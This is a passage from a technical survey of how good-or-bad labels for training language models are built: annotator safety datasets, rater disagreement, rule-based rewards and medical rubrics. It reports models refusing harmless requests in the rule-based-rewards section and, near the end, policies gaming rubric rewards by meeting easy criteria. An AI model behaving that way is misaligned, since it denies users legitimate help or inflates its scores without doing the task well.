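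*Explicit Preference Optimization (2025)* raises a related theoretical objection, that KTO training could in principle fail to converge. KTO's loss contains z₀, which changes with the policy, but each training step treats z₀ as constant, so training does not strictly minimise the loss as written. The paper also acknowledges that KTO can work well in practice.

Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) make a more basic criticism in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*. They argue that methods built on a fixed model of human preference lack statistical consistency, so more data need not bring the policy to the right answer if the assumed model is wrong. DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model, and KTO assumes a prospect-theory value curve. Like KTO, their alternative uses separate sets of good and bad outputs, but it trains the policy to reproduce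 the distribution of outputs labelled good. It stops raising an output's probability once the policy is 1/α times as likely as the reference model to produce it, where α is the assumed share of the reference model's outputs that would earn a good label. With α = 0.5, no output should become more than twice as likely as it was under the reference model.

In the two-output example with a 60–40 division of opinion, A makes up 60% of the preferred outputs, so a policy that reached this target would write A 60% of the time. Under DPO the result would depend on the reference model's starting odds, and under KTO the policy would drift towards always choosing the majority's answer. The guarantee holds only if the good and bad sets cover the same mix of prompts, an assumption that BCO's weighting was designed to relax, and if α is the same for every prompt, although models answer some kinds of question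 far better than others. Unlike KTO, the method does not ignore examples that are very unlikely under the policy, because an output labelled good keeps nearly its full influence however low its probability. Takahashi and colleagues define "true human preference" as the distribution of outputs that the annotator preferred, so with more data the policy comes closer to the labels, including the wrong ones.

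## Labels from hired annotators: safety judgements and disagreement

When people judge each answer separately, its label no longer depends on which other answer it was paired with. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a safety dataset from Peking University, gives an example. A user asks how to steal classified files from a government database, and both answers recommend phishing emails. Both are labelled unsafe, although the dataset also ranks one as less harmful than the other. Splitting that ranking into two labels, as in the KTO experiments, would have labelled one set of hacking instructions desirable.

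### From a list of harms to one label

The same research group had already built a larger collection of safety labels. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes it in unusual detail. Most of the prompts come from attempts to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies, and Alpaca-7B, a small early model, wrote the answers. A contractor selected 70 full-time annotators from about 200 candidates. They had a college education and good English, and each had to match the researchers' answers on at least 90% of a screening test. Their estimated average pay was roughly 2 to 2.6 times Beijing's minimum wage. The researchers acknowledge that the annotators had similar cultural backgrounds.

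An annotator reads the question and answer together and checks them against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse. The answer is labelled safe only if it is "risk-neutral" in every category, meaning the exchange neither creates nor promotes that kind of harm. Because the judgement covers the whole exchange, an answer to a dangerous question can still be labelled safe if it refuses or steers the user elsewhere.

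The label covers only safety. Under the guidelines, a factual mistake makes an answer unsafe only when it concerns personal safety, law or morality. In the guidelines' example, annotators should mark as safe an answer that confuses the events of 6 January 2021 with a Ukrainian election. A developer who treated every safe answer as desirable would therefore reinforce some false answers.

Requiring a clean result in every category also makes false alarms more likely as the number of categories grows. Suppose an annotator wrongly flags a harmless answer 1% of the time in each category, independently. With 14 categories, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99¹⁴, or about 13%. With the 19 categories in PKU-SafeRLHF, it would be about 17%. Many harmful answers belong in several categories, so an annotator who misses one may still catch another. A long checklist may therefore produce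 more false-negative labels (safe answers marked unsafe) than false-positive ones (unsafe answers marked safe).

The full BeaverTails dataset contains 333,963 annotations of 99,734 distinct question–answer pairs, an average of just over three per pair. About 55% of the annotations label the pair unsafe. An earlier release of 30,207 pairs had only one annotator per pair, and the researchers used it for their training experiments.

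### How the labels entered training

The researchers used the safety labels to train a cost model, which is a reward model for harm: a higher score C means a more harmful answer. Annotators had also ranked the answers to each prompt by harmlessness, and the training loss combines both kinds of judgement. For a ranked pair, it includes

−log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful))

and for each labelled answer it includes −log σ(sC), where s is +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe. The ranking term, like any purely pairwise loss, leaves open where safe ends and unsafe begins. The label term does this by pushing unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. When Ji, Hong and colleagues asked people to grade answers for safety, the cost model's zero point fell between the highest grade that counted as unsafe and the lowest that counted as safe.

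That zero point controls how cautious the policy becomes. Training maximises a helpfulness reward minus λ times the cost. λ rises while the average cost is above zero, which gives safety more weight, and falls once the average drops below zero. If annotators wrongly marked many harmless answers unsafe, the cost model would tend to place such answers above zero, and the policy would learn to avoid them. Neither paper measured how much damage wrong labels did, though other researchers have since deliberately flipped labels in PKU-SafeRLHF to find out.

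Ji, Liu and colleagues did compare several ways of using the judgements. GPT-4 judged each trained model against the original Alpaca-7B:

| Safety signal in training | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Cost model trained on labels and rankings | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| 14 category classifiers, highest probability | 74.0% | 64.5% |
| 14 category classifiers, average probability | 69.4% | 59.1% |
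| One ranking that mixes helpfulness and safety | 65.1% | 68.6% |

The rankings seem to have added information that the yes-or-no judgements lacked. Averaging the classifiers may have done so badly because an answer flagged in three categories is not necessarily worse than an answer flagged in one. But the comparison does not show how useful the single safe-or-unsafe label is, because the classifiers were trained on the 14 separate judgements instead.

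### What the agreement figures mean

Annotators in the full BeaverTails dataset agreed on the safety label 81.7% of the time. They agreed less often on the rankings for helpfulness (62.4%) and harmlessness (60.9%). Given the share of unsafe labels, chance alone would produce about 51% agreement on safety, so kappa is roughly 0.63.

Quality checkers also compared the annotators' work with the researchers' standard, and by the end of the project agreement was between 88% and 92%. If two annotators each departed from the researchers' judgement on 10% of answers, independently, they would agree with each other 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, which is close to the measured agreement between annotators. They would agree more often if they tended to depart on the same answers. The match therefore suggests scattered mistakes rather than a different standard that the annotators shared, though only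 tentatively, since the figures come from different checks. The comparison cannot reveal mistakes that the annotators shared with the researchers.

The cost model matched 95.6% of the held-out safety labels in the smaller release, more often than annotators in the full dataset matched one another. This doesn't show that the model was more accurate than the annotators, because the same team labelled the training and test data, and a model that learns the team's systematic errors scores higher by repeating them.

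For PKU-SafeRLHF, the researchers used GPT-4 to help with the labelling. They reported that manual labels had remained inconsistent "even with extensive training". GPT-4 proposed a label with an analysis, and a team of 28 annotators saw this proposal when making their own judgement. GPT-4 also did the first quality check, inspecting 20% of each batch. If fewer than 80% of the inspected labels passed, the batch went back for relabelling. Human checkers and then the researchers inspected smaller samples.

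Pairwise agreement ranged from 82.3% (GPT-4 and the annotators) to 88.2% (the project manager and the researchers). GPT-4's labels matched the researchers' slightly more often (86.2%) than the annotators' labels did (83.8%), which supports using it as an assistant. But annotators who have read the same suggestion no longer judge independently. If GPT-4 regularly misses some kind of harm, it can lead several annotators to miss it too and then approve their labels at inspection, which would raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

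The guidelines may also have raised agreement by excluding some questions. They list highly subjective questions and questions that need expert knowledge among those that annotators cannot mark. Leaving these out is sensible for a training set, but it removes many of the cases on which people would have disagreed most.

### What one label hides

Most annotation projects collect no more than three to five judgements per item, too few to show how opinion divides. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more. Raters judged a chatbot's last reply in conversations where people had deliberately tried to provoke it into unsafe replies. One part of the dataset covers 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in the United States and India. The other covers 350 conversations, and all 123 of its American raters judged every one. The researchers removed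 19 of these raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104.

The raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to detailed questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political statements and breaches of policy. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for how well language models simulate people's answers, reproduces one of the items. After some small talk about whether the user is all right, the chatbot tells the user that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. Raters had to decide whether this was unsafe for any reason. Readers might disagree about whether the reply is considerate or is cold to someone who could be in distress. Anyone turning these answers into good-or-bad labels must also decide what to do with "unsure".

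A majority vote gives a reply that most raters narrowly judge safe the same label as one that all of them judge safe. It can also hide a division between groups. Suppose 104 raters judge a reply that mocks a dialect. Of the 22 who grew up with that dialect, 18 call the reply unsafe, as do 16 of the other 82. The majority label is "safe" because only 34 raters called the reply unsafe, even though they included more than 80% of those who grew up with the dialect.

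Raters' backgrounds do seem to affect their judgements. Aroyo and colleagues cite earlier work in which African American and LGBTQ raters judged the toxicity of comments significantly differently from other raters. In their own data, they compared agreement within each racial or ethnic group. Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did on a standard reliability measure. When they instead used the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, white raters agreed significantly more and multiracial raters significantly less. These results measure agreement within each group, not which group found more replies unsafe.

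If all disagreement came from random slips, grouping raters by background would not change how much they agreed. The differences in DICES therefore suggest that slips were not the only cause. The groups may have held different values, but they may also have differed in how carefully they worked or how they understood the questions.

### What more raters can fix

Adding raters works well when their mistakes are independent. If each of three raters is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). With five raters, this rises to 94.2%, and a developer could bring it as close to 100% as the budget for raters allows.

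Voting works this well only because the raters' mistakes are independent. Suppose 10% of answers are so fluent that every rater misses the error in them. On the remaining 90%, each rater is independently right eight times in nine, so each is still right 80% of the time overall. A majority vote of three raters is now right 86.9% of the time, and adding more raters can't raise that above 90%. The raters also agree unanimously on the fluent answers, so a developer who uses agreement as a sign of quality will trust those wrong labels most. Where each rater is right less than half the time, voting lowers accuracy. For example, if three independent raters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time.

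Disagreement about values is different because the raters in the minority have not made a mistake that the others could correct. In the dialect example, about a third of all raters object to the reply. Objectors would be the majority on about 26% of random three-person panels, so small panels give unstable labels. A larger panel would almost certainly label the reply "safe", but it would only measure more precisely what most people in the pool think. It does not settle whether the developer should follow that majority or who should be in the pool.

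### Rating one output or comparing two

Researchers often assume that people compare two outputs more reliably than they rate one. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with machine translations from German to English. Sixteen university students rated 800 translations on a five-point scale, and another 14 compared the same translations in 400 pairs. Both groups saw some items twice, so the researchers could also measure whether people agreed with themselves. The figures are Krippendorff's alpha:

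| | Five-point ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| After adjusting for each rater's use of the scale | 0.28 | – |
| Average agreement of raters with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Agreement between the most self-consistent raters | 0.51 (8 raters) | 0.39 (5 raters) |

Raters agreed about equally, and poorly, whether they rated single outputs or compared them. They were somewhat more consistent with themselves when comparing, but the difference was not statistically significant. Agreement was higher for ratings only after the researchers adjusted for how harshly each person rated and then dropped the least consistent raters. A later paper, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), presents 0.51 and 0.39 as the main result. It mentions the filtering, but a reader who remembers only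 the two numbers would overestimate the reliability of single ratings.

The participants' comments help explain the pattern. Those who rated single translations struggled to weigh different kinds of error against each other, while those who compared pairs found it hard to choose when the two translations were similar or similarly bad.

The ratings were more useful than the comparisons for training. Kreutzer and colleagues trained a reward model on each kind of feedback and used it to improve a translation model. The starting model scored 27.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. Training with the ratings raised this to 28.1, and training with the comparisons to 27.8. Dropping the inconsistent raters left the score at 28.1, even though it greatly improved agreement. Replacing the human judgements with automatic scores based on reference translations gave almost the same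 results (28.2 and 27.8), so human inconsistency was probably not the main limit. The small number of judged translations may have mattered more.

This is limited support for good-or-bad labels. A five-point rating contains more information than a binary one, and the researchers averaged many people's ratings after adjusting for each person's use of the scale, which is impossible with a single binary label from an unknown rater. The BeaverTails figures, which do concern language-model outputs, show much higher agreement on single labels than on rankings, but the tasks were different. Anyone can find it hard to decide which of two sets of instructions for theft is less harmful, even when it is easy to see that both are unsafe.

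### Unanimous labels or any labels

If annotators disagree so much, a developer might keep only the items on which they all agree. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on Meta's character chatbots, tested this. Three annotators judged each preference pair, choosing the more engaging of two replies. The researchers then trained reward models on three versions of the data. One contained only unanimous pairs, another kept all three labels on every pair, and the last used one of the three labels at random. The table gives the accuracy of the models that scored each reply separately:

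| Training data | Tested on one random label per pair | Tested on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None of these labels | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All three labels | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

All three versions produced nearly the same improvement, which was clearly visible only on the unanimous test pairs. A second kind of model, which read both replies together, gained 5.0 to 5.8 points on the unanimous pairs and 1.5 to 2.4 points on the random labels, so the noisier test still showed a gain, but less than half of it.

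When three annotators split two to one, a label picked at random from the three is the minority label a third of the time. A model that always predicts the majority label would therefore score only 67% on these items. If half of the test items were split this way and training helped only on the other half, a four-point gain on that half would raise the overall score by only two points. Noise in training labels partly cancels out over many examples, whereas noise in test labels lowers the measured score and makes small improvements hard to see. This suggests that a developer with a limited budget should collect one label per item for most of the training data and save repeated labels for the test set.

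The result is limited to which reply people find more engaging, and Nie and colleagues warn that tasks with a factual answer may need stricter agreement. A test set of unanimous labels also leaves out contested cases, so a model could handle those badly without lowering its score. Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it seems, because three people choosing between two replies at random would all agree a quarter of the time.

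### Alternatives to a majority vote

Clearer guidelines are the easiest first step towards reducing disagreement. In the early weeks of BeaverTails, annotators decided in one step whether an answer was safe and how it ranked. They disagreed with the researchers about whether a false answer could be harmless and how a chatbot should discuss marijuana or gun control. The researchers rejected every batch for two weeks. They then separated the safety judgement from the ranking and broke it into yes-or-no questions, one for each of the 14 categories. Agreement with their standard rose by about 15% in quality checks, and over two months it went from 60–70% to 88–92%. Practice and frequent meetings probably contributed, but Ji, Liu and colleagues credit much of the improvement to the yes-or-no questions.

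The drawback of guidelines is that they can impose one answer to a dispute about values. The BeaverTails instructions treat strong opinions on controversial subjects as unsafe, and list comments on politicians and eating dog meat among those subjects. Annotators who follow this rule will agree with each other, but their agreement does not show that users would judge the same outputs unsafe.

Adjudication sends disputed labels to someone with more authority. In BeaverTails, annotators could flag a safety label that looked wrong, and the research team would correct it. This works well for slips and misread instructions, but it is slow. The BeaverTails quality-control team eventually became the main bottleneck, which is why the later project used GPT-4 for initial checks. An adjudicator also sees only flagged labels, and so misses errors that every annotator makes. On questions of value, adjudication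 replaces the annotators' opinions with the adjudicator's. The BeaverTails researchers asked for 90% agreement with their own judgement rather than 100% because a stricter target risked adding more of their own biases.

A developer can also keep the division of opinion as a soft label. If a share q of raters marks an output good, the classifier's loss becomes

−q log σ(r) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(r))

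which is smallest when σ(r) = q. The reward model then learns to predict 60% approval for an output that 60% of raters approve, where a majority label would push its prediction towards 100%. Keeping every rater's label as a separate training example has the same effect, because the losses add up to this formula times the number of raters. Meta's version with all three labels was therefore a test of soft labels in all but name, and it predicted preferences no better than one random label. Its advantage, if any, would lie in telling contested items from clear ones, which the accuracy scores do not measure.

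Soft labels need many raters to be precise. With three raters, the share who approve can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the standard error for an output with 60% true approval is 28 percentage points. With 104 raters, it is about 5. Soft labels also let the developer choose a threshold other than one half. A rule that treats an output as unsafe when 20% of raters object would catch the reply that mocked a dialect. But with only three raters, one rater's mistake is enough to label a safe reply unsafe under this rule. If each rater wrongly objects to a safe reply 5% of the time, 14% of safe replies would be labelled unsafe.

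The share alone still does not distinguish careless raters from careful ones with a different opinion. Statisticians have long dealt with the careless ones by estimating each rater's error rates. The standard method is named after Dawid and Skene, who published it in 1979. It assumes that every output has a true label that nobody observes, and works as follows:

1. Use the majority vote as a provisional estimate of each output's true label.
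2. For each rater, estimate from those labels how often they mark good outputs good and how often they mark bad outputs good. Also estimate the overall share of good outputs.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each output is good, giving more weight to votes from accurate raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the new probabilities in place of the provisional labels, until the numbers stop changing.

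Suppose half of all outputs are good, and the procedure estimates that all three raters pass 95% of good outputs. It also estimates that one strict rater passes 10% of bad outputs and two lax raters each pass 60%. The strict rater marks an output bad, and the lax raters mark it good. The probability of these votes is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.045, if the output is good, and 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.60, or 0.324, if it is bad. The probability that the output is good is therefore 0.045/(0.045 + 0.324), or about 12%, although the majority approved it.

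The method needs answers labelled by more than one rater, so it could not have helped with the smaller BeaverTails release, where each answer had one annotator. It also assumes that raters make mistakes independently of each other, given the true label. If the two lax raters pass the same flattering answers, their agreement may lead the method to estimate that they are accurate and that the strict rater is unreliable. Because the method has no category for a reasonable minority view, it also counts disagreement from a rater whose values differ from the majority's as error, and gives that rater less weight in future.

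Another approach predicts each rater's answer separately instead of assuming one true label. Aroyo and colleagues report that earlier work by Davani and others did this with a shared network and improved performance on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech. A developer could then see which raters would probably object to a new output. This requires many labels from each rater and a record of who gave them, which large projects with changing staff may not have. To train a single policy, the developer must also decide how much each rater's predicted label should count.

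## Labels from written criteria: rule-based rewards and rubrics

Even a model that predicts each rater's answer doesn't show what standard the rater applied. A developer can instead write the standard down and attach it to the label, so the record shows, for example, that a reply gives financial advice and not merely that somebody thought it was bad. BeaverTails did this in part by giving annotators 14 yes-or-no questions. Narrow questions also suit language models, so developers now leave much of this work to a grader, a language model that decides whether an output meets a written criterion.

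### Sparrow's rules

DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow is an early example in which people still made the judgements. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, gave it 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". A participant saw one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it in conversation, and then judged whether it had. The researchers used these judgements to train a classifier that estimates the probability that a conversation breaks a given rule. Because the rule is part of the input, one classifier could cover all 23.

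In reinforcement learning, Sparrow's reward combined its average rule score with a score for how much people would prefer the reply. After this training, people trying to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. But training did little to improve how well it followed the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice and legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on these rules out of concern for participants' well-being, and web searches often gave Sparrow convincing support for answers that broke them.

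The labels also contained human errors. Raters did not always agree on whether Sparrow had broken a rule, and some requirements were ambiguous. Participants who had just spent a conversation trying to cause a violation may have been too ready to see one.

### From written guidelines to a reward

OpenAI's rule-based rewards replace most human judgements with a grader. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) start with guidelines that sort requests into categories and assign each a type of response. A request for malware calls for a hard refusal, which consists of a short apology and a statement that the model cannot help. Someone who says they want to die should get a soft refusal, which acknowledges their feelings and gently encourages them to seek help. A request to classify a hateful text calls for an ordinary, helpful answer.

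The researchers then break these descriptions into 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an output, such as "it contains a short apology", "it criticises the user's request or values" and "it contains unsafe content". For each proposition, the grader reads the conversation with some instructions and answers yes or no. The reward uses the probability the grader assigns to "yes", so an uncertain judgement counts for less than a confident one.

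The propositions also define five classes of output, from ideal to disallowed. To get the probability of a class, the researchers multiply the probabilities of the propositions that define it and rescale the results so that the five classes add up to 1. The total reward is then

R + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where R comes from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is a probability from the grader or the probability of a class, and each w is a weight.

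To find the weights, the researchers had a language model write four outputs for each of about 6,700 prompts. For a prompt that called for a hard refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. The guidelines already determine their order, so nobody had to rank them. When output a should beat output b, the fitting penalty is

max(0, 1 + total(b) − total(a))

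which disappears once a leads by at least one point.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to create a bomb. The model trained with rule-based rewards answered, "My apologies, but I cannot help with that request." A model trained only on helpfulness also refused, but it added that it did not want to provide such information and explained its role at length. The researchers classed this answer as a bad, judgemental refusal. The table compares these two answers with a hypothetical one that gives instructions. The numbers are invented, and the example uses only four propositions and one class.

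| | Short refusal | Judgemental refusal | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| States that it cannot comply | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Judges the user | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Contains unsafe content | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Ideal refusal | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Helpfulness score R | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Total reward | 2.83 | 1.03 | −0.93 |

For the short refusal, the probability of the ideal class is 0.98 × 0.99 × (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.01), or 0.94, if we skip the rescaling. Suppose the fitted weights are +2 for an ideal refusal, −1 for judging the user and −3 for unsafe content. The total reward is then 1.0 + 2 × 0.94 − 0.02 − 3 × 0.01 = 2.83. The helpfulness score alone would have ranked the instructions first, but adding the weighted terms puts the three answers in the right order and more than a point apart, so the fitting penalty is zero.

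A developer who wants a binary label can apply a cut-off to each probability. Mu and colleagues did this when they evaluated their models, and counted a hard refusal as having good style only if it fell into the ideal class.

### The comparison with human safety labels

For comparison, the researchers trained another model on safety data from annotators who had worked with similar guidelines for months. The annotators rated four outputs per prompt from 1 to 7, and the researchers turned these ratings into comparisons to train a reward model. Members of the research team then judged each model's outputs without knowing which model had written them.

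| Training | Outputs without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained on human safety data refused about 15% of the requests it should have answered. In one case, it refused to explain how to steal a base in baseball. Rule-based rewards reduced such refusals to 3% but allowed some unsafe outputs. The paper's headline score, 97.1 for rule-based rewards and 91.7 for human data, weights the two kinds of failure equally. On 790 unsafe prompts from real users, the model trained on human data avoided unsafe content about 99% of the time, while the one trained with rule-based rewards did so 95% to 96% of the time. A developer who considers an unsafe answer much worse than a needless refusal could reasonably prefer the human data.

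Much of the over-refusal seems to have come from the choice of examples, not from wrong labels. The first model trained on the human data refused every harmless request in the test set. Only a third of the harmless prompts in that data came with a refusal labeled bad, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The researchers then added bad refusals by hand, and the table shows results for the model trained on the corrected data. Lim and colleagues' Singlish experiment had the same problem when every output labeled good was a refusal.

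A grader avoids this problem because it scores whatever the policy writes during training. If the policy refuses a harmless request, it loses reward immediately, whether or not anyone collected such an example. The experiment's results may therefore reflect the value of labelling fresh outputs as much as the difference between graders and people.

### How good the grader was

The researchers hand-labelled 518 outputs to tune and test the grader's instructions. The largest grader, comparable in size to GPT-4, averaged 93.6% accuracy across propositions, compared with 74.8% for the next size down and 43.8% for the smallest. The largest grader's accuracy ranged from 99.6% on threatening language to 82.9% on whether an answer was complete and accurate, which takes more judgement. These figures may be slightly too high because the researchers tuned the instructions on the same labels.

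Fitted weights can compensate for some grader errors. The second-largest grader was right only 10% of the time about whether an output contained anything beyond a brief refusal, so most of its answers were the reverse of the truth. A negative weight can turn a consistently reversed answer back into useful information. This may help explain why, with that grader, the total reward put a worse output above an ideal hard refusal in only 0.57% of test comparisons. On harmless requests the error rate was 5.4%, compared with 1.5% for the largest grader. (These test outputs had faults planted in them on purpose, which probably made them easier to rank than real ones.)

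Training with larger graders led to fewer needless refusals but made little difference to safety. Policies trained with hand-set weights generally refused more harmless requests than those trained with fitted weights.

### HealthBench and criteria for a single prompt

The same few propositions can cover thousands of refusals, but medical questions need more specific criteria, since a good answer about chest pain has little in common with one about a child's rash. For such questions, developers use a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often weighted, written for one prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) trains models on rubric scores and treats a program's check of a maths answer as a rubric with one criterion.

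HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known example. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 health conversations and physician-written rubrics. A grader, originally GPT-4.1, reads a conversation, a response and a criterion, and marks whether the response meets the criterion. OpenAI also asked physicians to make the same judgement for 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, and published the results.

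*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed these 60,896 judgements and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, most of which had only two judges. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance, is a little under 0.4. For the GPT-4.1 grader, HealthBench reports a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. F1 combines the share of a grader's labels in a class that are correct with the share of that class's true members that it finds. Macro F1 averages the scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer class counts equally. Physicians' rates of agreement with each other and with the grader both range from 55% to 75%, so by this measure the grader agrees with a physician about as often as another physician does.

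A later check on 52 HealthBench cases, *JHealthBench-L* (2026), was slightly less favourable. English-language graders reached a balanced F1 of about 0.67 against physicians, compared with 0.73 between physicians. On Chinese clinical rubrics, the two graders in *ClinConsensus* (2026) averaged 0.76 and 0.78.

Graders with similar agreement rates can have opposite biases. *MAM-AI* (2026) ran five graders on 6,853 criteria that physicians had judged. GPT-5 marked nearly 19 percentage points fewer criteria as met than the physicians did, while the largest open models marked more. A grader that always answered "met" would have agreed with the physicians 77% of the time and would have rewarded every output equally. Agreement also depends on the human standard used. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a grader that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only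 51%.

Some physicians were stricter than others, but this explained only 2.4% of the variation in their labels. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the remaining 82% or so was specific to the case. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Adding a patient's age or current medication to a test case might therefore help more than removing medically difficult cases, though missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

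### Criteria taken from people's comments

Writing rubrics takes a lot of expert time, but people who comment on an answer often state their criteria without being asked. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) build training data from such comments. They point out that the good-or-bad labels used by KTO depend on an unknown mixture of correctness, helpfulness, coherence and other qualities. Each label in their format, binary flexible feedback, answers a yes-or-no question about a named principle, such as the accuracy of the information.

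The researchers, at the chip company NVIDIA, started with 40,821 prompts from a public dataset. Each came with two responses, and each response had up to three written comments. They turned the comments into labels as follows:

1. A language model lists the principles that a comment mentions, quotes the supporting passage and records whether the response satisfies each one. A complaint that corrected code has no explanatory notes, for example, becomes "includes inline comments: no".
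2. A program discards any principle whose quotation does not resemble the original comment closely enough, which removes 2.2% of them.
3. The researchers drop principles that a response only partly satisfies (13.8%), because words such as "slightly" mean different things to different people. They also drop general "helpfulness".
4. They keep a principle only if every other annotator of the same response mentioned something similar, as measured by a text-embedding model.

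The last filter cut about 1.2 million principles to 100,000, and merging those with the same meaning left 33,000. Three volunteers then checked a sample of 126, and their majority view matched the extracted label 88.9% of the time. This agreement rate measures whether the label is faithful to the comment, not whether the comment was right.

Requiring every annotator to mention a principle protects against eccentric opinions, but it also discards labels for faults that only a careful reader would find. If one of three annotators notices that a statistic is false and the others don't discuss accuracy, the label is dropped. Wang and colleagues accept losing some correct principles to gain precision. When they loosened or tightened the similarity threshold, the resulting reward models did worse.

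Their simplest reward model takes a prompt, a response and a principle and predicts "yes" or "no". The reward is log P(yes) − log P(no), which is about 2.2 when the model gives "yes" a 90% probability and 0 when both answers are equally likely. The table shows how often reward models of this kind and two alternatives chose the better answer on two benchmarks.

| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
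|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between outputs | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| One fixed principle | 79.9% | 71.4% |
| Many principles, but always tested on accuracy | 81.9% | 70.9% |
| Many principles, with a suitable one for each type of test | 83.6% | 76.3% |

The model trained on labels for named principles did best, but much of its advantage depended on being given a suitable principle at test time. When the researchers always asked it about accuracy, it scored no better on JudgeBench than a model trained on one principle.

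They also built a much slower reward model, which reasons before it answers, and used it to train a 32-billion-parameter policy. The policy's score on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 44.0 to 55.6. Training with a reward model based on comparisons raised it only to 47.5, but that model did not reason before scoring, so the gap may partly reflect the extra reasoning rather than the labels.

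### Turning several judgements into one label

Grading with a rubric produces one judgement per criterion, and the developer must choose a rule for combining them. Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The rubric gives 5 points for warning about bleeding, 3 for suggesting a safer painkiller and 2 for advising the user to check with a pharmacist. The weighted score is the number of points earned divided by the 10 available.

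| Output | Criteria met | Weighted score | All must pass | Score of at least 0.5 | Warning required, and at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All three | 1.0 | Good | Good | Good |
| B | Warning and painkiller | 0.8 | Bad | Good | Good |
| C | Warning only | 0.5 | Bad | Good | Good |
| D | Painkiller and pharmacist | 0.5 | Bad | Good | Bad |

The same judgements produce one, four or three good labels, depending on the rule. Output D still counts as desirable at a threshold of 0.5, even though it leaves out the warning, the most important part of the answer. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would exclude D, but also C, which contains the warning. With equal weights, D would score 2/3 and C 1/3.

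The combining rule also determines which grader mistakes matter most. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria and the grader judges each correctly 90% of the time, independently. If all ten must pass, a flawless output gets a good label only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and an output that fails one criterion gets a good label about 4% of the time. If only seven must pass, nearly 99% of flawless outputs get a good label, but so do 20% of outputs that meet only six criteria. As with the BeaverTails checklist, the strict rule mainly produces false negatives, while the lenient one produces more false positives.

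Averaging rule scores can make a serious failure look minor. Sparrow's training reward used the ordinary mean of its rule scores. If a reply certainly follows 22 of 23 rules but has only a 1% chance of having followed the other, its mean score is still 0.96. To choose between finished replies, Glaese and colleagues used the geometric mean, which would be 0.82 in this case. This lowers the score more for the violation, but a reply that people strongly prefer could still be chosen.

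Training rewards a policy for exploiting generous rules. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how, under a weighted sum, a response can miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones. It proposes grouping some criteria so that the policy earns credit only if it meets all of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an output fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) points out that criteria can also depend on one another. For example, an answer should not earn points for explaining its diagnosis well if the diagnosis is wrong, but a simple checklist would award them.

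Weights can distort the total reward even when the grader is right about every criterion. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) considers graders that give each criterion a score instead of a yes or no. Suppose that adding headings raises one score from 0.1 to 0.9, while correcting an error raises another from 0.4 to 0.6. With equal weights, the headings add four times as much to the total. Converting each score to pass or fail removes this imbalance but creates many ties. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, compares several outputs to the same prompt, and the policy learns nothing from the comparison if they all get the same reward.

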